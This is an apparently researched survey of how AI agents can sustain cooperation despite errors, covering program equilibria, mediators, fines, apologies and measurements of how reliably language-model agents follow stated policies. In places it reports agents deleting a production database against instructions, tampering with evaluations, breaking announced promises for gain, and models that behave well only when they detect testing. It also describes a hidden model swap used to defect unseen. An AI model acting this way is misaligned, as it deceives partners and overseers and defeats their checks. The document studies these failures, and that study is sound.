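When both policies have the same cutoff and one owner lowers its own by a small amount d, the other policy stops cooperating for noise values in the strip of width d just below the old cutoff. The owner's own policy stops cooperating in that strip and in the next strip below it. With G = 2, the change is unprofitable only if the lower strip is no more probable than the upper one. This is true below the peak of the noise distribution, where values become more likely towards the peak. Above the peak, the lower strip is more probable, so the owner gains more from its own defection than it loses from the other side's. Under normally distributed noise, half of all values lie below the peak, so the policies can cooperate at most half the time. Each owner then gets at most 1.5, compared with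 2 from full cooperation.

The result is much less severe when cooperation is worth more. For the standard example, the same calculation gives a maximum cooperation rate of about 96 percent under normal noise, with a payoff of about 2.9. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation is impossible however large the benefit, because only a policy that ignores the number would always cooperate, and the other side could gain by defecting against it.

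Owners might also tamper with the measurement. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the case where each owner tries to make the difference look like 0 to the other side and sometimes succeeds. (Their printed condition for equilibrium always holds, so it is apparently a misprint.) In the standard example, full cooperation survives if the attempts succeed at most two thirds of the time. The same limit applies to a program that sometimes skips comparing the two texts.

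### Which bargains similarity can support

In principle, a single number measuring the difference between the players' policies can support every equilibrium outcome that full access to source code can. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. In the proof, they pick one policy for each player and define the difference as 0 if both players submit exactly these policies and 1 otherwise, so any other policy triggers punishment.

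Such a measure has little to do with similarity in the ordinary sense. With G = 2, it can support an outcome in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only two thirds of the time, even though their policies are plainly not alike. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore ask what a more natural measure would allow. They require three things of it:

- It treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.
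- A player can make its policy look as different as possible from the other's, whatever action it wants to play.

If the game is also symmetric and each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the standard example, then any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. If one player were getting less, it could usually do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy, since a copy looks at least as similar and shares equally in the result. If there is a best equilibrium, its payoffs are therefore unique. This removes much of the uncertainty about which outcome the players will settle on, which Tennenholtz's folk theorem leaves open. The players still have to avoid the worse equilibria, such as mutual defection.

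The measure must treat both policies equally. Suppose that one policy always recognises an exact copy, while the other mistakes a copy for a stranger 5 percent of the time and defects. In the standard example, the owner of the policy that makes mistakes gets 3.05 and the other owner gets 2.85. This is an equilibrium as long as such errors are rare. The owner whose policy sees its partner less accurately does better, and so has no reason to improve its measurement.

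### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

The theorems show that cooperative policies exist, but not that a learning system would find them. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma. One function represented cooperation and another defection, each with ten inputs and three outputs, and a network cooperated to the extent that its outputs were close to those of the cooperative function. Each network also received a noisy measurement of the average difference between the two networks' outputs. Each network's payoff was −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected.

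The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains from cooperating only if its opponent already rewards similarity, which a random opponent does not do. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against exact copies of itself and against random networks, and learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect as the difference grew. When these networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from defection to cooperation, and the two sides' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average.

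The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, then unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the preliminary training can make networks too tolerant of differences. Random networks are easy to tell from copies, but an uncooperative opponent that has been trained may look much more like a copy. A tolerance threshold set too low causes the same problem.

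### Acting on a belief about the opponent

Duclaux and colleagues describe imperfect observation more generally. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The opponent's actual program determines this belief, but the belief may not reveal which program that is. At one extreme, the belief assigns probability 1 to the actual program, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, the belief is the same whatever program the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

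Between these extremes, players can have a lot of information about each other's programs and still be unable to use it. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it submits, any belief it receives and any action it might prefer, it could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game lead to the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game.

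If a player's action in some equilibrium were not its best reply to the other's action, the player could replace its program with one that looks identical but plays the best reply. The opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the player would gain, which contradicts the equilibrium. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Revealing a program's author, programming language and most of its code does not help cooperation if the part that decides whether to cooperate stays hidden.

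Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency cooperation needs, using their library of eight programs and payoffs equivalent to the standard example. Each program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain who they were. They call the required probability the program's caution. The level of transparency, from 0 to 1, is the average fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a level of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits on average, about as much as a choice among three equally likely programs.

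Each side's beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the opponent's actual program, and Duclaux and colleagues tried two measures of resemblance. One counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the other compares their code. The table shows the lowest level of transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which each type of cooperative equilibrium appears. In the partially cooperative equilibrium, each side chooses at random among three programs, both cooperate 61 percent of the time, and each gets a payoff of 2.5 in the standard example.

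| Caution | Full cooperation (behaviour) | Partial cooperation (behaviour) | Full cooperation (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every population reached full cooperation when transparency was at or above the level needed for it, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium, and every population ended in mutual defection when transparency was just below that level. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 changed the outcome from universal defection to universal cooperation.

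There are a few exceptions at low transparency when beliefs depend on behaviour. At a caution of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, other partly cooperative equilibria exist within narrow ranges of transparency, such as 0.34 to 0.37 for a caution of 0.9. Populations in these ranges never settle, and both sides cooperate about 20 percent of the time on average. The clean thresholds also depend on whether DUPOC can prove in time that another program's search will fail, which is an open question. The table assumes that it can't. If it can, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but the more cautious programs can also cooperate fully in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps in between.

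These levels depend on the programs' decision rule as much as on their information. Each program is at distance zero from itself, and the eight all differ in both behaviour and code, so the opponent's actual program is always assigned the highest probability. Programs that acted on the most likely candidate could therefore cooperate at any level of transparency above zero. The programs in the experiment instead add up probabilities and cooperate only if the total meets a fixed requirement, so they defect against opponents they could have identified. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds partly because cooperation is unwelcome between AI agents whose job is to check one another.

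### A known prompt and unknown weights

Two companies whose agents run on language models may exchange prompts but keep secret their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds to a prompt. Each side then sees part of the other's policy exactly and none of the rest. How useful the prompt is to the other side depends on whether its owner can change the weights.

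An owner that can secretly choose which model runs its prompt can deviate without being detected. It can display a prompt that promises cooperation and run it on a model trained to break that promise. The other company reads the same prompt either way, so its agent's response can't depend on which model the owner chose. Suppose 90 percent of owners who display such a prompt use a model that follows it, with lapses 5 percent of the time, and the rest use one that always defects. A reader who knows these figures expects cooperation with a probability of 0.855, which would satisfy a tolerance threshold of 0.8. But the 90 percent figure isn't stable, since any owner can gain by switching to the defecting model. As more owners switch, the prompt becomes weaker evidence that an agent will cooperate.

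The situation is much better if the owner cannot alter the weights, for instance because both companies rent the same model from a provider that truthfully confirms this and discloses every instruction the model receives. Any deliberate change in policy must then appear in the prompt, where the other side can see it and respond. The companies may not know how often the model slips and would have to estimate this from its behaviour, but this uncertainty about execution does not let an owner defect unseen.

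An inspection can deter a provider from substituting a model even if it doesn't always reveal the substitution. As with skipped text comparisons, revealing it one time in three is enough in the standard example, provided that the other side's agent defects when the inspection reveals it. The provider could also publish a number for how differently the two agents behave, without revealing any weights, but the number would have to compare the complete agents, not just their prompts. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that agents could also cooperate on learning that similar training procedures had produced them.

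Another option is to let the other side query the agent before the encounter. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this leaves the owner free to deviate on any input the tests don't cover. A model that recognises when it is being tested can also pass every test and still defect when the payoffs are real, so tests can deter defection only if the agent can't tell them from the real encounter. Simulation-based programs rely on the same condition.

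## Contracts, mediators and penalties when the parties slip

Agents can also rely on a third party, such as a trading platform, an escrow service or a court, to enforce a bargain. The partner then no longer has to notice and punish a defection, so the partner's own slips weaken the threat of punishment less. But the enforcer can make mistakes too, and each slip now brings a penalty that someone has to bear.

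### Handing over the decision

In a 2010 paper, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet described a very general arrangement of this kind, which yields another folk theorem. Each player submits a commitment device, which chooses that player's action in response to the devices the others have submitted. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, explain that such devices check which devices the others submitted, rather than what those devices will do. Like Tennenholtz's programs, they therefore cooperate only with exact matches, a weakness that Peters and Szentes pointed out in 2012. An agent's own slips matter only when it chooses its device, because it has nothing more to do after submitting it.

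A mediator, as Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz defined it in 2009, acts for any player that delegates its decision. In the standard example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player that delegates alone. A player that delegates then gets 3 instead of 1 if the other player does too. If the other player acts for itself, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting, so it carries no risk.

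Suppose that each agent, with probability e, mistakenly defects instead of delegating. One such mistake makes both sides defect, as one faulty program text does, so when e is 5 percent, each agent's expected payoff is again about 2.8. The payoff rises to 2.87 with a more lenient mediator that, when only one agent delegates, cooperates on its behalf 65 percent of the time. Delegating is still the better choice at 65 percent, but not at 66 percent.

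### A price for defection

Agents under a contract still choose their own actions, but the contract changes the payoff of each action. Suppose an agent that defects owes the other agent a fine F. If both defect, the fines cancel.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | F, 4 − F |
| Defect | 4 − F, F | 1, 1 |

Defecting gains an agent c = 1 but incurs a penalty of F, whatever the other side does. If an agent's intended action flips with probability e, intending to cooperate rather than defect raises its probability of cooperating by 1 − 2e, so it is worth (1 − 2e)(F − c). Flips shrink this advantage, but for any e below 1/2, an agent should still intend to cooperate as long as F is at least c.

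The benefit b doesn't appear in this condition. Programs that read each other's code have to be more responsive when b is smaller, but a fine of 1 is always enough. A reward works like a fine. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which each player promises to pay the other for cooperating. Between two players, the net payments are the same as under a fine of equal size.

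Two equally reliable agents break even on payments over time, but a less reliable agent pays more than it receives. If one agent slips in 10 percent of rounds, the other slips in 2 percent, and the fine F is 1.5, the less reliable agent pays 0.15 a round and receives 0.03, a net loss of 0.12. The table shows the two agents' average payoffs at different fines and what an owner gains for each slip its agent avoids.

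| Fine | Agent that slips 10% of the time | Agent that slips 2% of the time | Owner's gain per slip avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, if both still intend to cooperate | 3.04 | 2.72 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.96 | 2.80 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.92 | 2.84 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.96 | 2 |

The two payoffs always add up to 5.76, so the fine only changes who bears the loss. A fine of 1 is enough to deter deliberate defection, but it gives owners no reason to make their agents more reliable. At a fine of 3, equal to b, each agent fully compensates its partner for a slip. Its owner then gains 2 from each slip avoided, which equals the two sides' combined loss from a slip.

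### When the monitor is wrong

The enforcer also has to know what each agent did. If it misreads an action with probability m, a defector pays the fine F with probability 1 − m and a cooperator pays it with probability m. The fine therefore deters defection only if F(1 − 2m) is at least c, the gain from defecting. The minimum fine is 1.25c if the enforcer is wrong 10 percent of the time, 2c at 25 percent, and 5c at 40 percent.

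Misreading also makes fines a poor measure of reliability. If 10 percent of actions are misread, an agent that slips in 2 percent of rounds is fined in 11.6 percent of them, and it had cooperated in five out of six of those cases. At a fine of 1.5, misreading reduces the net payment between the two agents in the table from 0.12 to 0.096, because both are sometimes falsely accused.

If the fine goes to the partner, the partner has a motive to make false accusations. The parties can remove this motive by destroying the money, which Geffner and colleagues allow in their model, but then each agent pays fines and gets nothing back. With a perfect monitor, an agent's average loss per round is the slip rate times the fine, or 0.075 for a slip rate of 5 percent and a fine of 1.5. With a monitor that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the loss rises to 0.21, so a bad monitor's errors can cost honest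 agents more than their own slips do.

### Who would refuse to sign

Raising the fine by 1 changes an agent's payoff by its partner's slip rate minus its own, so the more reliable agent wants a high fine and the other a low one. If the alternative is mutual defection, both should still accept any moderate fine, since a payoff of 2.80 is much better than 1. A fine can be any size if the players are perfectly reliable, because they never pay it, but an unreliable agent has to be more careful. With a fine of 10 and a partner that slips 2 percent of the time, an agent that slips more than about 24 percent of the time does better by refusing the contract and defecting.

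An unreliable agent has more reason to refuse a contract if the parties already cooperate without one. Under the most generous tit-for-tat, as calculated earlier, an agent that flips 10 percent of its actions gets 3 and a perfectly reliable partner gets 2.7. A contract with a fine of 1.5 would change these payoffs to 2.95 and 2.85. The contract would reduce their combined losses, but the unreliable agent's owner would reject it unless the other side offered something in return.

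If owners know more about their agents' slip rates than about others', a refusal suggests that an agent is unreliable. An owner might prefer to disclose the slip rate directly. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend commitment devices to private information. Their devices can disclose what a player knows, but only to players whose devices meet certain conditions. In their main example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also find its weak point. It can safely admit them only if the other side has committed not to attack that point.

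Such devices can provably support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it without revealing their own information. These include fully efficient outcomes that neither unconditional disclosure nor ordinary commitment devices can always reach. Players in this model know their private information and cannot disclose anything false, whereas an owner may have only a rough estimate of its agent's slip rate. A slip by the recipient is also harder to repair when private information has been disclosed, because no later payment can make the recipient forget it.

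Contracts need the consent of both sides for another reason. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promises of payment can do harm if each player can make them without the other's consent. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other. The best outcome overall is for the first to swerve and the second to go straight, with payoffs of 1 and 2. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. Swerving is then ruinous for the first driver, so the second has to swerve, and their payoffs are 2 and 0.

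Geffner and colleagues prevent this by having players commit to payments in small instalments, and any player can end the process after each one. In one of their games, both players get 0 if they choose A. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3. In each of six stages, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if both choose B, so they end up with 4 and 3. If either player deviates, both stop and choose A. The method can reach the highest possible total payoff in almost any finite game, provided that each player gets more than in the original equilibrium.

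Small steps limit what a dishonest player can gain at any stage, but they create more opportunities for slips. If something goes wrong in 2 percent of stages, the six-stage deal fails 11 percent of the time. With instalments of 0.1, it would need sixty stages and fail 70 percent of the time.

### Excusing accidents

The contracts so far impose strict liability, meaning that an agent pays for every defection, intended or not. If a contract excuses accidents, which may seem fairer, the owner keeps what its agent gained by defecting and has a reason not to fix the problem.

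Excusing accidents also protects agents that can pass off a deliberate defection as an accident. If the enforcer is fooled with probability x, deterrence requires the expected fine, F(1 − x), to be at least c, the gain from defecting. With F = 1.5 and c = 1, the enforcer can be fooled at most one time in three. Under strict liability the enforcer does not have to establish intent, which may be hard to do with a language model whose stated reasons are not a reliable record of why it acted.

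A middle course between these two rules is for the agent to take a penalty for its slip and for the partner then to carry on as before. Evolutionary game theorists have modelled such penalties as apologies. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a paper on the evolution of guilt, summarises the literature by saying that apologies can work if they are costly, impossible to fake, or some combination of the two.

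Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (2013), studied a strategy that proposes a commitment before the first round, cooperates, and pays its partner γ as an apology if it defects by accident. A partner that defects without apologising must pay a larger compensation, δ, and the relationship ends. The arrangement can be exploited by fake committers, which always defect and always apologise, and by fake apologisers, which agree to the commitment but then defect and never apologise.

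In one simulation, players imitated success and played ten rounds on average, with a 5 percent flip rate, a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, an apology of 2 and compensation of 2.5. The population spent 75 percent of the time with everyone using the committing and apologising strategy. When players could apologise but not make commitments, the apologising strategy's share was only 23 percent, while fake apologisers had 48 percent.

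Like a fine, the apology has to exceed c, because otherwise a fake committer profits every time it defects and pays. Proposing a commitment also has a cost, so in this example the apology has to exceed about 1.08 for the honest strategy to have an advantage over fake committers. For it to have an advantage over fake apologisers, the compensation for not apologising has to exceed about 2.15. Without compensation, an apologising strategy can gain this advantage only if the benefit of cooperation is more than six times its cost. The best apology size was also much larger with commitments than without them.

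In a later model from *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015), players choose what to do after an agreement breaks down. When apologies were impossible, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and took revenge by defecting in every remaining round once a partner had defected. The population still cooperated more than it did without agreements. But an agreement that ends at the first defection gets shorter as players become less reliable. In a game of ten rounds on average, it lasts about 8.5 rounds at a flip rate of 1 percent and 3.7 at 10 percent.

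Apologies made the most difference at the higher rate. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues set the cost of cooperating at 1 and the compensation for breaking an agreement at 4. Apologies that cost between 1 and 4 worked best and greatly increased cooperation. When the apology cost less than 1, players that repeatedly defected and apologised took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone. When it cost more than about 7, revenge became the better policy again. Players that demanded a larger apology than they offered always did badly.

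These apologies are all payments. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examines apologies between language-model agents, which can produce words with almost no effort, so their apologies need some other support, such as compensation, to deter a fake committer.

### When the agents run the scheme themselves

A system of payments doesn't need an outside enforcer if the agents calculate the payments themselves, but then they can also make mistakes in running it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. Their protocol, DRIVE, is for agents that learn by adjusting their behaviour to increase a numerical reward. After each action, the agents exchange messages and change their rewards.

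1. An agent whose reward is at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. Each agent adds the lowest difference it received to its reward and subtracts the lowest difference it sent.

Suppose that one player in the standard example always defects and the other always cooperates. The defector reports 4 and the cooperator replies with 0 − 4 = −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 4. The defector is in effect fined 4. The penalty for an isolated slip is much smaller, because the reply depends on the neighbour's average. If two cooperating agents average 2.9 and one slips, the reply is 2.9 − 4 = −1.1, which leaves the agent that slipped with 2.9 and the other with 1.1. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that the protocol would respond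 more strongly to systematic exploitation than to single accidents.

With two players, the penalty disappears if the defector sends no report or the cooperator sends no reply. If this exchange succeeds with probability r, a persistent defector in effect faces a fine of 4r, so cooperation is still the better choice when r is at least 1/4.

Deliberate silence is a more serious problem. Altmann and colleagues concede in their appendix that no scheme based on self-reported rewards can punish an agent that both defects and stays silent. They argue that a defector gains no stable advantage by withholding its reports, because it also gives up the benefits of the exchange. This is unconvincing in the two-player game, where two cooperators send each other differences of zero, so a silent defector has no benefit to give up. In the paper's table of payoffs, it keeps the full 4.

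Larger groups can withstand more failures to reply. Because an agent adds only the lowest difference it receives, one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise it. Penalties therefore work throughout a network if every agent that reports has at least one neighbour that follows the protocol. (Altmann and colleagues call these neighbours a dominating set, but members of a dominating set don't normally need a neighbour within it.) Two compliant agents are enough in a group where everyone is connected, while a ring of twelve, where each agent has two neighbours, needs at least six.

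The same rule lets one neighbour penalise an honest agent by exaggerating its own losses in a reply, whatever the other neighbours say. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they address non-compliance only in theory. Their experiments test how well DRIVE works when the size of rewards changes.

### What language models do with these arrangements

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several of these arrangements using six language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models played four games, each with an instruction to maximise its own points:

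- a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2;
- a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other's prices;
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns;
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund.

In the repeated version, two players stayed together and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation versions, partners changed every round, and players saw their partner's recent record and, in some versions, the records of that partner's earlier partners. To set up mediation or contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal.

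The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps. The reputation versions could not be simulated this way.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
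|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, wider record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most of the lead that contracts had over mediation came from the public goods game. Contracts and mediation did about equally well in the other three games, and simple repetition did better than both in the trust game.

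Changing partners cut the average gain by roughly half or more. Results were worse when the models had more information, although Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium when players can see the wider record. With changing partners, the models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

Selection reduced cooperation without a supporting arrangement, but brought it close to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts. The models that became more common were those that did well against other cooperators. An operator that can't choose which agents it meets should therefore expect results closer to the averages than to the last column.

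In most cases, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and all players accepted the winning contract even more often. Some models were worse at acting on a good proposal than at agreeing to one. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, averaged 0.24 under mediation, compared with 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, partly because it often failed to delegate.

Tewolde and colleagues varied only how many past rounds the players saw and how likely the game was to continue. The software always carried out the chosen actions and payments correctly, so the experiment measures how well language models use these arrangements when enforcement is perfect. GPT-4o sometimes identified an action such as delegating as the best choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", which had the same effect as a slip.

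## How reliably language-model agents carry out a stated policy

The calculations so far treat the slip rate e as known, but for a language-model agent, someone has to measure it. Researchers have measured how often such agents fail at ordinary tasks, how far their play strays from simple strategies, how often they act against what they announced, and how often they promise things they cannot do. None of these measurements is quite a slip rate, because in most of this research the agents had no stated policy to depart from, or no instruction to keep to what they had announced.

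### Failures on ordinary tasks

An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use cases like this to argue that an average success rate leaves out much of what matters about an agent. They propose twelve measures of reliability, which cover how consistently an agent behaves when it repeats a task, how well it performs when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause.

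If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore differ in consistency. An agent that succeeds at every task 95 percent of the time scores 0.81, while one that always succeeds at 95 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1.

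The gap widens when an agent has to succeed repeatedly. The chance that an agent succeeds at a task k times in a row, called pass^k, is 95 percent for the predictable agent at k = 20 but only 36 percent for the erratic one. Most of the theory assumes erratic agents. If two of them used the Grim policy, which defects permanently after any defection, they would complete 20 rounds without an error only 13 percent of the time.

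If success meant doing what the policy prescribes, p would be 1 − e and the consistency score would be (1 − 2e)², the square of the responsiveness of a partner prone to flips. A score just over 1/9 would then deter defection in the standard example, so even a rather inconsistent agent could sustain cooperation.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The agents attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off random sampling of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors in the hardware. They warn that this setting may overestimate reliability for models that need random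 sampling to perform at their best.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. This could matter a great deal for a conditional policy, because an agent that pays before checking whether the other side has paid breaks the condition even though it takes the right actions.

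Most models coped well when the testers made tools time out or return errors, which suggests that technical failures need not often cause lapses. They did worse when the testers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, though the effect varied a lot between models. The same model may therefore have different slip rates under two prompts that state the same policy in different words.

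After each task, the agents also rated their confidence that they had succeeded. Recent models' ratings matched their average success rates better than older models' did, but on GAIA they were no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent may therefore know roughly how often it slips without knowing when it has slipped. Contrite tit-for-tat requires players to recognize their own slips so that they can accept punishment for them.

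An agent can fail a task without breaking its policy, for example because it cannot find an obscure fact, and it can also break a rule while completing a task. The study's closest measure of whether agents follow their policies is compliance, the share of tasks in which another language model, acting as judge, finds no violation of rules such as checking a customer's identity. The newest models broke such rules much less often than older ones. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a poor sign for agents that have to pay each other fines.

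Success rates can also hide deliberate rule-breaking. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that agents that can run code or use the internet have many unintended ways to get a good score. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes an experiment in which coding agents built on older models, including Claude Opus 4, faced a simple sorting task under varying pressure. When the task was impossible, they often tampered with the evaluation even though the prompt explicitly forbade it, and often admitted it. This comes closer to breaking a stated policy than most benchmark failures do. But the rate of tampering depends on how often agents face tasks they cannot do honestly, so it does not apply to a bargain that both sides can keep.

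### Noise inferred from play

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) estimated an error rate directly from repeated games. They had each of five commercial models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against itself, for 200,000 decisions in all. They compared each player's ten moves with four simple strategies: constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. The implied noise rate was the fraction of rounds in which the player departed from the best-fitting strategy.

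The prompts stated the payoffs as penalties to minimise, and the experiment multiplied all of them by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling changes the units but not the incentives. The table gives the average noise rate for each model and the rates at the two extremes.

| Model | Average | Smallest payoffs | Largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
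| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

If these averages were flip rates, two agents like Grok 4.20 that used the most generous tit-for-tat could cooperate about 89 percent of the time, and two like GPT-5.4 Nano about 68 percent. GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be too unreliable for win-stay, lose-shift, which stops being an equilibrium at a flip rate of about 15 percent.

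But the players were not given a strategy to follow. They were told to minimise their own penalties, and one line told them that they were cooperative or selfish. An agent's play can therefore be far from the best-fitting strategy even if the agent made no mistakes in carrying out its own plan. The players knew that the game would end after ten rounds, and the last round is an obvious place to defect. An agent that carried out a plan to cooperate nine times and then defect could get an implied noise rate of 0.1.

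The distance can also be small when an agent doesn't follow its assigned strategy. An agent told to play tit-for-tat that cooperated in every round, whatever its partner did, would get a rate of zero because its moves fit constant cooperation perfectly. Choosing the best fit of four strategies after the fact also makes random play look less random. A player that tossed a coin in every round would depart from the nearer of the two constant strategies in 3.8 of 10 rounds on average, and from the nearest of all four less often, so its average rate would be below 0.38 instead of 0.5. Han and colleagues call a fixed chance of flipping each action "a coarse abstraction" of what makes a model depart from a rule.

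The line about being cooperative or selfish was the closest thing to a stated policy, and some models did the opposite of its apparent meaning. Qwen3 cooperated 7 percent of the time when told that it was cooperative and 80 percent when told that it was selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the prompt presented the game as a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" could mean helping either one's partner or the interrogator. An agent that misunderstands its instructions in this way carries out the wrong policy quite reliably, rather than making occasional errors, and every copy given the same prompt will do the same.

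### Breaking an announcement because it pays

A public announcement gives researchers something definite to compare an agent's action with. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games, played in groups of three to five. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same ones. They told each agent what it and the others had publicly announced, instructed it to maximise its payout, and asked for its actual choice. There was no penalty for breaking the announcement. The experimenters sampled five answers in each scenario and took the most common one as the agent's decision.

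On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of the announcements. This rate is much too high to be accidental, and the voting procedure nearly rules out accidents. A model that slipped at random 5 percent of the time would slip in a majority of five votes in only about one scenario in a thousand.

Results from the individual games suggest that GPT-5 ignored its announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish. GPT-5 broke exactly half of its announcements in this game. It broke 83 percent in the public goods game, where players decide how many of their five tokens to contribute to a common fund. Ordering the expensive dish and contributing nothing always pay best, so an agent that ignored its announcements and chose the best-paying action would break any announcement that it would order the cheap dish or contribute tokens.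 These made up half of the assigned announcements in the Diner's Dilemma and five sixths in the public goods game, which matches GPT-5's results. How often such a model breaks its announcements therefore depends mostly on which ones the experimenters assign.

How often a model broke its announcement also depended on who would gain. When a model could gain by doing so without harming the group, it broke its announcement 73 percent of the time on average. When its gain would come at the group's expense, it did so 38 percent of the time. Departures that harmed both the model and the group were the rarest, occurring in 19 percent of the cases where they were possible. These come closest to being mistakes, though some may have been gambles that others would break their own announcements.

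Shi and colleagues also had a language model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no sign that the agent was aware of breaking a promise. The agents seem to have worked out the most profitable action without giving the announcement any weight, although they had to give only a brief explanation and may have considered more than they wrote down. This still counts as strategic deviation, which requires only that an agent departs from its policy because doing so earns it a higher payoff. Such an agent should respond to a fine whether or not it mentions its promise.

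The repeated answers give something closer to a slip rate. If a model's most common answer in a scenario is its policy there, the share of other answers is how often it departs from that policy in the same situation.

| Model | Announcements broken | All five answers agree | Answers that differ from the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 92.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 85.8% | 4.4% |
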